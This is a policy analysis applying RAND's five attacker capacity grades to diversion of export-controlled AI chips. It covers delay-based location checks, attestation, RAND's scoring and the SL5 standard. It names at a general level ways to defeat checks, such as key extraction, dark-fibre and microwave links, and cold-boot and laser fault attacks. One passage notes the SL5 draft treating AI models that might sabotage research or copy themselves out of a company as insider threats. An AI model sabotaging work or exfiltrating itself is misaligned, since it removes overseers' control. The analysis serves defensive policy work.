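# Grading the attackers: applying AI weight-security capacity scales to chip diversion

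## What is chip diversion, and why grade the people behind it?

Chip diversion is the movement of an export-controlled chip to a place or user that its export licence or the law forbids. These chips are the processors that train and run large AI models, chiefly the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Only a handful of companies design and manufacture them, which makes them easier to control at the source. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips companies may sell abroad and under what conditions. A diverter is any person, firm or state body that carries out or commissions diversion.

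Which chip sales are legal changes with policy. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, a Bloomberg report from early December 2026, the Trump administration had let Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 case by case, Nvidia had since stopped selling it to them, and Congress was preparing to bar sales of the newer Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. Licences also bind the buyer. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), licensees must identify and document downstream users, restrict resale and re-export, and keep unauthorised third parties from using the chips remotely. The report calls it doubtful that anyone can verify much of this inside China, where a buyer can redirect chips after import and hide the real beneficiary behind a shell company.

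Diversion often begins with a sale that looks lawful. A company in a country the ban doesn't cover orders the chips, usually already built into servers, and the export papers name that country as the destination. Someone then repacks or relabels the goods and ships them on. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes a case that US prosecutors brought in March 2026, in which servers allegedly travelled from the United States through Taiwan and Southeast Asia and entered China in unmarked boxes, while replicas took their place at inspections. No court had ruled on these allegations.

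Export paperwork records where a chip is supposed to go, but not where it is a year later. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Location verification is a proposal to address this by checking, after sale, that a chip is in the region where it is supposed to be.

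Such a check addresses only the "place" half of the definition. It cannot detect a forbidden user renting a chip over the internet while the chip sits in its licensed data centre in Malaysia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) makes this point when discussing separate Commerce Department rules on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

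The obvious tool would be GPS, and it is a poor one here. A GPS receiver works out its own position and reports it, so the verifier has to trust the report. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the cost of faking a GPS signal at about $200 and adds that satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre. Methods that rely on nearby phone masts or wifi routers have a similar record of manipulation, and would typically need an antenna on the chip. The paper favours measuring how long a message takes to reach the chip and come back:

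1. A server in a known place, which IAPS calls a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number (the challenge) and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key, a secret stored inside it, and returns the signed reply.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that a holder of that key answered, and the freshness of the number shows that nobody recorded the answer beforehand.
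4. The landmark multiplies half the round-trip time by the top speed of the signal, which gives the greatest distance at which the chip can be.

IAPS notes that the chip could instead start the exchange by sending a message that contains the current time. Having the landmark start it has the advantage that only the landmark's clock matters, which the chip's owner can't access.

The distance *d* between the chip and the landmark satisfies *d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2, where *v* is the signal speed and *t* is the round-trip time. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 ms, or 5 ms each way, puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark. The chip is normally much closer, because cables do not run straight, routers add delay, and the chip needs a moment to compute the signature. All of these lengthen the round trip, so ignoring them makes the bound looser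 but still valid.

Whether 1,000 km is precise enough depends on how far the landmark is from China. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the southernmost Chinese province, so a chip that replies to a Singapore landmark within 10 ms is not in mainland China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply in under about 1.5 ms to show the same. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because a chip that takes 40 ms could be 4,000 km away or nearby on a bad connection. Using several landmarks helps, since the chip must be within the maximum distance implied by each reply.

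A dishonest owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away than it is, but cannot make it seem closer, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. IAPS therefore separates finding a chip anywhere in the world, which it considers unsolved in several respects, from showing that a chip is not in a restricted country, which needs only a fast reply from an allowed place. It thinks a system for the second task is probably worth building as soon as possible, and expects a software-only version to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology also found, in a September 2026 analysis, that signal checks were the cheapest of the options under discussion in Congress, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

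The paper also describes how a diverter could cheat using dark fibre, here meaning a private line free of other people's traffic. This works when the verifier has estimated distance from the speed of ordinary internet traffic, which is tempting because the purely physical bound is so loose. If ordinary traffic travels at half the speed of light in fibre, the verifier would read a 10 ms round trip as 500 km, but a diverter with a private line could answer from almost twice as far. A bound based on the speed of light in fibre would still hold against dark fibre, but not against a microwave radio link, which carries signals at close to 300 km per millisecond. Against someone able to build one, the radius for a 10 ms round trip grows to about 1,500 km.

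### Device keys, attestation and tampering

The timing shows that whatever holds the device key is near the landmark. We can conclude that the chip is there too only if we assume the key has never left the chip.

The device key is also used for attestation, in which a chip sends a remote party a signed statement proving its identity and the state of its software. IAPS treats location verification as one form of attestation. A commercial example is Fleet Intelligence, data-centre monitoring software that NVIDIA (2026) made generally available on 11 May 2026. A program on the server requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs with certificates held on the device. An NVIDIA service then compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. NVIDIA supports attestation on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations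 but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. This is a sizeable gap because vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sell H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Attestation would expose the alleged replica servers, since a dummy has no key to sign with. It does not help once somebody has copied a key. A diverter who extracts the key from a chip in Shenzhen can load it into an ordinary computer in Singapore, which will answer the Singapore landmark in a millisecond or two with a valid signature. The landmark then measures the distance to that computer instead of to the chip. Tee and Happel address this problem in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They propose to recognise a GPU by a hardware fingerprint, a pattern in the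 individual device, instead of by a stored key, and report re-identifying GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. Their tests were a small proof of concept, so it remains open how well the method would work across hundreds of thousands of chips, or against an owner who tries to imitate a fingerprint.

Two properties of the hardware affect whether a key stays in its chip. Tamper resistance is how difficult it is to physically alter or read a device. A chip is more resistant if, for example, cutting into its package destroys the key. Tamper evidence means that physical interference leaves traces an inspector can find, as with a broken seal. Tamper resistance has to work while the diverter is alone with the chip, while tamper evidence helps only if an inspector later sees the genuine device.

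### The law and Nvidia's software in December 2026

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Accounts differ on what it requires. The House committee on China described it as a mandate for location verification in a press release that is the basis of Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, citing Bloomberg, described it as light regulation that does not require location tracking or remote shutdown, accepts existing security practices, and lets the Commerce Secretary waive some rules.

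The wording of the committee's version supports the second reading. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures and includes periodic audits at the buyer's site. Commerce would choose among these options and have up to a year after enactment to impose one. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the permitted methods as facility inspections, company attestations (sworn declarations, unrelated to device keys) and location pings. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an inspection on a predictable date gives the owner time to move incriminating hardware. The objection seems sound to the extent that Commerce settles for scheduled visits.

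Eastland reported that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the bill, with minimal changes, to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If passed, the Act would only help the government to locate diverted chips. Infobae points out that it contains no power to switch them off. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to check its own operating licence.

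Nvidia has moved faster than the bill. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* recounts a December 2025 Reuters report that the company had built an optional feature that estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia itself announced an opt-in monitoring service that customers install themselves, which it released free of charge in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. In November, Nvidia made enrolment a condition for new cloud partners in Southeast Asia, and on 30 November it said it would also require the software of "neoclouds" (providers that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia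 will also check customers' sites after delivery.

It is less clear what the tool would prove about location. Nvidia's technical post of May 2026 explains attestation in some detail but describes no delay measurement, and TecnoAndroid notes that the November announcement gave neither a timetable nor a method for checking position. Shortly before that announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who runs the software. A diverter can also leave the software off, so a missing report would have to count as a warning, and someone would have to keep a register of which chips should be reporting.

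### Secure against whom?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that of course they could do it. Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked for confirmation. Supporters of tracking can also point to Google, which already tracks its own AI chips, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. But Google is checking machines it owns in its own data centres, where nobody is trying to defeat the check. The two sides may disagree about feasibility partly because they have different opponents in mind.

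The IAPS paper is more careful about this than most of the public debate, because its ratings depend on the adversary. It rates GPS-type methods as probably adequate against a company that regulators supervise closely and that fears being caught, but inadequate against anyone with a moderate or high incentive to cheat. It expects delay measurement to deter most adversaries, though technically advanced ones could still manipulate the results. Adding a central register of chips, it concludes, would make large-scale cheating impractical for most non-state groups. Calling any of these systems "secure" is therefore of little use without specifying the attacker.

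The draft law's central clause also doesn't specify which attackers Commerce should plan for. As Rehman quotes it, the clause calls for a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable". A signed ping is reliable against a reseller with forged invoices and no laboratory, but it may not be against a state institute that can take fifty chips apart to learn how to read the key from another.

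With a graded scale of attackers, Commerce could require a mechanism to withstand attackers up to a stated level, set a higher level for shipments large enough to attract better-equipped diverters, and state openly that it does not require protection beyond that level. Chip designers would know when to stop adding tamper resistance. Each layer adds to the cost of every unit sold, and without a specified attacker there is always one more attack to defend against. Testers would know how much time and equipment to allow themselves before they pass a design.

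In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a scale for a related problem, the theft of an AI model's weights, which are the learned numbers that determine what the model can do. The scale grades those who might attempt such a theft into five levels of operational capacity, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. No published work appears to apply those levels to chip diverters, and it is not obvious that they fit. Someone who wants the weights generally has to get into another organisation's network or building, whereas a diverter has the hardware in their possession and can keep it for years.

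## How does RAND grade attackers who want model weights?

RAND wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) to give AI companies and policymakers a common way to say how much security is enough. Some companies had already published policies that tied security to a model's dangers, but these did not yet contain concrete security plans. RAND paired each of the five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, with a security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, should withstand operations up to OC3. To connect the two scales, RAND listed attack vectors, which are distinct ways to advance an attack, such as bribing an employee or opening a protected device. It then estimated how likely each grade of attacker is to succeed with each one.

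Someone who steals a model's weights can misuse the model without paying to train it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Besides the weights and computing power, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights.

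### The five operational capacities

The table condenses RAND's definitions, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprinted unchanged.

| Grade and title | People | Skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure | Prior access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | None | None |
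| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure | None |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Experienced information-security professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure | None for outsiders; significant for insiders, who have far fewer resources |
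| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experience in several professions, including cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Not specified |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | Expertise in those professions years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State-level, plus the same state resources | Developed over decades |

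The figures are rough ceilings because each definition covers operations comparable to its description or less capable. A team of three professionals with $200,000 is above OC2, so it falls in OC3. RAND describes the grades as thresholds along a continuum, not as five distinct kinds of attacker.

The budget per person rises unevenly across the grades, from $1,000 at OC1 to $10,000 at OC2, $100,000 at both OC3 and OC4, and $1 million at OC5. An OC4 operation's advantages over an OC3 one are ten times as many people, more time, a wider range of professions and the help of a state. A criminal group can hire more hackers, but it can't easily buy some of that help, such as legal cover or a tap on a national telephone network.

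The budget covers only the specific operation, not what the attacker built beforehand, which is a great deal for OC4 and OC5. RAND warns that a state's marginal cost for one more attack is much lower than the full cost of developing the capability.

RAND's category titles sound like kinds of organisation, but RAND treats them as intuitive examples. It grades operations, using the definition under each title, which takes precedence over the title itself. Experienced hackers who attack targets at random ("spray and pray") are running OC1 operations. A capable hacker group doing low-priority work is at OC2, though the same group might reach OC3 against a target it cares about. The leading cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and reserve OC5 for a handful of operations. Grading an attack therefore requires some idea of how many people worked on it, for how long, with how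 much money and what kind of support, even when a state is known to be behind it.

By definition, each grade also includes the capacities of all lower grades. A single number can therefore describe an attacker, and a defender who prepares for OC4 can assume that the preparations also cover OC3.

RAND puts insiders in OC3 because robust defence against them takes about as much investment as defence against a criminal syndicate. The measures against insiders and syndicates overlap only in part, so SL3 has to include both sets. Resources alone would suggest a lower grade of OC1 or OC2 for an insider such as a disgruntled researcher who wants to copy the weights, who is one person with little money and perhaps no hacking infrastructure.

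This seems sensible in practice, but RAND ended up grading insiders by how hard they are to stop, and everyone else by what they bring to the attack. It also makes OC3 unusually mixed. When RAND estimated how well OC3 attackers can carry out an attack, it used whichever type of OC3 attacker would be best at it, which might be a hacker group for one attack and an employee for another, so there may be no single OC3 attacker who has all the abilities RAND attributes to the grade.

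### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion says 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government specialists in information security, six prominent people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two experts on insider threats. RAND doesn't describe any group as specialising in hardware security, though some interviewees may well have known the field.

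From the interviews and the literature, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors. It looked for evidence that somebody had used each one successfully in the real world. Where it found no public evidence, it kept a vector if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them testified that real cases existed. The vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
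- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribes, extortion and getting an agent hired

Physical access is the largest category, with seven vectors. They range from leaving a doctored USB device around the office for a victim to plug in, which costs little, to military takeover. RAND's example of a takeover is the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when soldiers broke into data centres across the country.

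The experts then estimated how feasible each vector is for each grade of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, a 2 means 20 to 40%, a 3 means 40 to 60%, a 4 means 60 to 80%, and a 5 means more than 80%.

RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly advances the attacker towards the weights, even if no model is stolen. Breaking into a company laptop that offers a route to the servers would count, even if several more steps remained, but breaking into one with no useful permissions would not.

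The target is an average technology company with only the security that is available everywhere, which RAND equates with SL1. Some vectors consist of defeating a particular defence, such as a tamper-resistant device. Because rating these makes no sense if the company lacks the defence, the experts assumed it was present.

The scores also combine three considerations that one might want to keep separate: whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the cost and risk. Willingness can matter a lot, as it does for military takeover. RAND says that a state or an exceptionally large criminal organisation would not find it too difficult to seize a facility, but that doing so would be enormously costly and would probably provoke serious retaliation. The scores are low, at 1 for every grade up to OC4 and 2 for OC5, because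 even an attacker able to seize the facility probably wouldn't try.

A low score can also look more reassuring than it should, because it covers only one operation against one target. RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts, but gives no worked example. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the top of the band for a score of 1, and the attempts are independent, three attempts give a 49% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8³) and ten give 89%. These figures are probably too high for a single persistent thief, whose attempts are rarely independent because whatever defeated the first may well defeat the second. They better fit many separate thieves who try different targets.

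The scores are rough. RAND collected initial estimates, showed the experts tentative scores, asked for corrections, and then held workshops where the experts could argue with each other. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or qualitative remarks, so RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. It also discarded claims that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a group could not do something its members had already done.

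### From scores to security levels

RAND used the scores to decide at which security level a defence is first needed. A defence against a particular vector belongs in the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector, meaning that a single operation by them has more than about a one-in-five chance of succeeding.

Take the vector that RAND calls "penetration of physical hardware security". Some devices have physical protection for the secrets inside them, for example smartcards and hardware security modules (dedicated machines that store cryptographic keys and use them on request). An attacker who has reached such a device still has to get past the protection. RAND lists several ways to do this:

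- In a cold boot attack, the attacker freezes the memory with liquid nitrogen and restarts the machine with special software, which can recover encryption keys that would otherwise have faded away.
- Decapsulation means removing the cover of a chip so that the attacker can study its circuits or copy its code.
- Glitching disturbs the clock or the voltage at a chosen moment, so that the processor misbehaves and may, for instance, skip an instruction.
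- In laser fault injection, the attacker fires a laser at a transistor while it is operating, which can open access to restricted files.

RAND thinks that probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale develop this expertise, though skilled state actors could develop it too. The scores are 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. Because OC4 is the first category to score above 1, the defence belongs in SL4, and an organisation that aims only for SL3 can leave it out.

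OC5 scores 3, which means that a thousand people with a billion dollars and knowledge years ahead of the public would have only about an even chance against a protected device. Part of the reason the score is not higher is probably that it includes the attacker's ability to carry out any other attacks that have to come first, which in a weight theft means reaching a machine inside somebody else's guarded data centre.

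The next table gives the scores that RAND published for six vectors. The last column follows from applying the rule to each row.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defence first needed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking people into giving access) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and exploiting an individual zero-day (a software flaw unknown to the vendor) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
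| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | SL3 |
| Penetration of physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

RAND is particularly interested in attack vectors that score 1 for attackers up to OC3 and higher for more capable ones, because a company that has only worried about criminals may never have considered them. RAND counts eight of these vectors, although its table seems to show nine. They include sending an agent to apply for a job at the company and side-channel attacks, in which the attacker infers secrets from a machine's power use, sound or radio emissions.

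Because the rule depends only on whether a score is above 1, the difference between a 1 and a 2 can change the security level at which a defence is required. If the experts had given OC3 a 2 for hardware penetration, the defence would have moved down to SL3, and many more organisations would need it. Whether OC5 scores a 3 or a 5 does not affect the level.

The rule was also only a starting point. RAND adjusted the levels in repeated rounds with the experts to allow for interactions between measures and for the need to have several layers in case one fails. The result is a benchmark for each level, a list of the minimum measures that a system at that level would probably need:

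- SL1 relies on standard products and good habits, such as multifactor authentication and the ordinary protections of a cloud provider.
- SL2 applies industry best practice throughout the organisation. The weights stay on servers and off employees' own machines, and guards control who enters the data centre. Insiders are still outside its threat model, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.
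- SL3 restricts who can touch the weights and through what software, adds a programme against insider threats, and requires two independent layers of security.
- SL4 requires four independent layers. It no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, so it adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave and confidential computing, which protects the weights while a processor is using them.
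- SL5 requires eight layers and keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use. Everyone who enters needs supervision, and staff routinely inspect the devices.

RAND is less confident that the higher security levels would stop the attackers they are meant for. It says that an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations. In 2024, RAND thought that SL5 was not yet achievable and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

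Extra strength in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. A company with excellent network security can still lose its weights if a thief takes a laptop with a forgotten backup copy on it. RAND declined to say which level any given model needs. Its benchmarks describe what protection against a chosen attacker probably takes, and the company or its regulator chooses which attacker to defend against.

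### How far to trust the scale

The scale's most basic limitation, which RAND concedes when introducing it, is that the five grades reduce an attacker's funding, skill, workforce, infrastructure and existing access to a single number. That works when these qualities rise together, as they tend to do between a hobbyist and an intelligence agency, but less well when an attacker is strong in one and weak in others. For example, a criminal group with $50 million, fifteen people and no government behind it has five times the budget of OC4 but is much closer to OC3 in everything else. RAND advises picking the grade that best fits the operation, then adapting the defences wherever the attacker differs from the description. This is reasonable, though two careful people could follow it and still arrive at different grades.

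The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They also broadly agreed on the security measures for SL1 and SL2, had minor disagreements about SL3, and disagreed deeply about the levels above that. A few experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. Because their views differed so much, an average may describe an opinion that few experts held.

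The experts' opinions varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and nontrivial access to data, which together contain 18 of the 38 vectors, but relatively little on conventional hacking. RAND attributes the wide variation to these attacks being outside the digital realm, seldom studied by academics, or used by only a few attackers. Hardware penetration is among the disputed vectors, so even its scores of 1 up to OC3 are uncertain estimates. They are somewhat more reliable than its scores for OC4 and OC5, though, because the experts tended to agree about the weaker attackers across all the categories.

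If the scores are wrong, RAND suspects that they are too low. Experts can only score the attacks they know about, and capable states have used new methods for years before anyone else discovered them. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an estimate based on public cases will miss many attacks. RAND adds that a company in a country whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets will find it significantly harder to protect its weights than the scores imply.

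The scores also date from 2024. RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly: all five AI-specific ones, plus social engineering and password cracking. It marked none of the physical attacks. That seems right for liquid nitrogen and lasers, though the skill to use them could spread faster than the equipment.

### The 2026 extension to algorithmic insights

RAND has since adapted the scale to a different asset, which sets a useful precedent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked what it would take to protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are valuable because they multiply the effect of other inputs, such as computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

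An insight is harder to guard than a file of weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and a company can keep them on a few servers and limit how fast data leaves. An insight may be in code, design documents, a chat channel and the heads of forty researchers, and someone can give it away in a few sentences of conversation. But an insight is less immediately useful to a thief. Stolen weights can be run as they are, while using a stolen training method takes computing power, data and engineers, so a thief without these would have to sell it to someone who has them.

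Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts in AI research, safety, hardware, and software security. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. Before the workshop, the experts filled in an assessment that asked them to evaluate the operational capacities, among other things. But the published version kept all of the 2024 wording, including the budgets.

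The number of attack vectors rose from 38 in the 2024 table to 44 in the new one, in the same nine categories. Six are labeled as new and specific to insights: elicitation in conversation, former employees, shoulder surfing, surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from inside them, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks what it has learned. It is a coincidence that the total also rose by six, because the new table drops password cracking and model distillation (training a copycat model on another model's answers) and adds several other entries, such as seduction and the removal of storage devices. Penetration of hardware security is still listed.

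To decide what belonged on the list, the team applied a five-part test. A vector had to:

1. directly help an attacker to reach or learn an insight;
2. be feasible, or have evidence to support its feasibility;
3. require security measures distinct from those for other vectors;
4. differ from the 2024 vectors, or need modification to apply to insights;
5. be something that security professionals could clearly tell apart from the others.

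The fourth condition can't have excluded much in practice, since RAND says it inherited most of the vectors directly. Still, the test would be easy to reuse for another asset by replacing the word "insight".

The scoring seems to have changed since 2024 more than the 2026 paper acknowledges. The paper says it followed the 2024 method, but it also says that experts rated each vector with a yes or a no, and that the team then aggregated the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. On that account, a 5 would mean that nearly every expert thought the attack feasible, whereas a 5 in 2024 meant a success rate above 80%. Experts can all agree that an attack is feasible and also agree that it usually fails, so it would be unwise to read a difference between the 2024 and 2026 scores as a trend.

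The team also asked the experts how well the defences would work, and calculated "gap scores" that compared the attackers' perceived strength with the strength of the protection. It then adjusted draft levels that looked too weak or too strong. The result is a separate set of five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each meant to defend against attackers at the operational capacity level with the same number. The original levels are now called weight security levels, WSL1 to WSL5, to avoid confusion.

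Protecting weights starts with gathering the copies in a few controlled places. People's knowledge can't be gathered this way, so protecting insights relies on compartmentalizing information so that fewer people know all of it. At ISL3 this means formally classifying data and dividing the network. At ISL4 and ISL5 it can mean shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. The insight levels also build on the weight levels, because anyone who steals the weights can learn some of the methods from them. A company can still aim for different levels on the two scales, such as WSL4 and ISL2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to target its weights.

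The extension gives some support to the idea that the five capacities can be applied to a new asset while the vectors and defences are worked out afresh. A budget of $1 million and ten professionals mean the same thing whether the target is a file or a training method. But this was a fairly easy test, because the defender was still an AI company, the attackers were still spies, criminals and employees, and the aim was still to steal an organisation's secret information. It did not test the parts of the definitions that concern access, such as the condition that an OC1, OC2 or outside OC3 attacker starts with no access.

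### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort within the Institute for Security and Technology, works only on the top level of the scale. It wants American AI companies to be able to reach SL5 at short notice if they decide they need it. Its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, credits RAND with the 38 vectors and the five levels, and says that current best practice at frontier companies does not reach SL5. The group expects that, on the present path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI systems can automate AI research.

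In March 2026 the Task Force published a preliminary draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. In it, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) take their adversary almost word for word from OC5. This adversary is the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the attack with a state's infrastructure behind them. The lower grades have no comparable role in this threat model. The Task Force uses the scale mainly to define one very strong opponent and then ask what a company would have to build.

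The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting, because the aim is to have SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. It requires an isolated network with the weights in single-site enclaves, and a physical limit on how much data can leave each enclave. The buildings follow some of the American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, including double-door entrances that stop anyone from slipping in behind an employee. The draft leaves some large questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help.

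RAND's 2024 work covered only theft. The Task Force's draft standard keeps RAND's attacker but also covers sabotage, both by corrupting a model or its training data and by making the systems unavailable, and it extends protection to research, software, inputs and outputs. It treats AI models that might try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company as a form of insider threat. The description of OC5 can apply to all of these threats, because people and money are useful for most kinds of attack. RAND's feasibility scores can't, because they count an attack as a success only if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, and wrecking a data centre may be much easier than stealing a secret from it.

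The draft also sets stricter requirements for the chips themselves than most security guidance does. Under the draft, AI accelerators such as Nvidia's GPUs should have an identity installed in the hardware, secure storage for keys, and attestation. They should protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them or physically attacks the chip, so they need tamper protection around the computing cores and any memory that holds unencrypted data. Thiergart and colleagues find that current products fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area in the server's main processor rather than on the GPU itself. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks. Because new security features take years to design into a chip, Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to approach the manufacturers while the architecture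 can still be changed.

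## Which of the scale's assumptions fail when the attacker owns the device?

Chip designers usually assume that a chip's owner wants to protect it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that monitoring AI chips reverses this assumption, because the users could be the attackers.

RAND built its scale for the usual case, where the defender holds the asset and other people try to reach it. It assumes that the attacker has to gain access, has limited time and wants to avoid detection. It also assumes that the defender can repair flaws, that the target is usually in another country, and that the attacker wants to copy a secret. All of these assumptions change for a diverted chip, though not always in the diverter's favour.

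### Access

RAND treats gaining physical access to the hardware as a separate attack, with scores that run from 1 for OC1 and OC2 to 4 for OC5. A diverter has the chip before the attack starts, so every grade would score 5, which helps amateurs the most.

RAND's score for getting past a device's own protection also no longer applies once the attacker owns the device, because it partly reflects the difficulty of reaching the device. OC3's score of 1 for penetrating hardware security means the attempt succeeds at most 20% of the time, possibly because the attacker often fails to reach the device. If OC3 attackers reach it 40 to 60% of the time, as their score of 3 for physical access implies, their chance of opening a device they already have could be as high as 50% (0.2 ÷ 0.4), which would be a score of 3. The same division gives OC4 a chance of 33% to 100%. RAND did not make this calculation,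 and it is valid only if the experts' scores fully included the difficulty of reaching the device. Even so, the published 1 is weak evidence that a criminal group with its own chips would fail.

Ownership also removes most of the defences around the device. Guards, visitor logs and sweeps for unauthorised equipment only work in a building that the defender controls. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests tamper-evident security cameras for chips in untrusted hands, but a diverter won't let anyone install them. All the independent layers of security that RAND asks for at its higher levels would have to be in the chip or its enclosure.

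The owner also controls the electricity. O'Gara and colleagues warn that electronic safeguards may stop working without power, and suggest backup batteries or a continuous power supply during shipment. Another option is an enclosure with tiny manufacturing irregularities from which the device derives a cryptographic key. Drilling into the enclosure changes the irregularities, so the device can no longer derive the key, even if the power was off at the time.

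It is unclear how well such protections would work on AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that much hardware security research concerns smartcards and other low-power devices, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and its enclosure has to let the heat out. Manufacturers would probably have to adapt existing designs substantially.

The diverter has complete access only to the device itself. Owning a GPU doesn't give the diverter a login to the chipmaker's network or a copy of its signing keys, so attacks on those are as difficult as before.

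### Time

RAND gives each grade of attacker a limited time, but the owner of a chip can work on it for as long as the chip is worth having. Four years seems a reasonable assumption for that period, because Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022 and Transformer reported some years later that vendors in Shenzhen were openly selling it.

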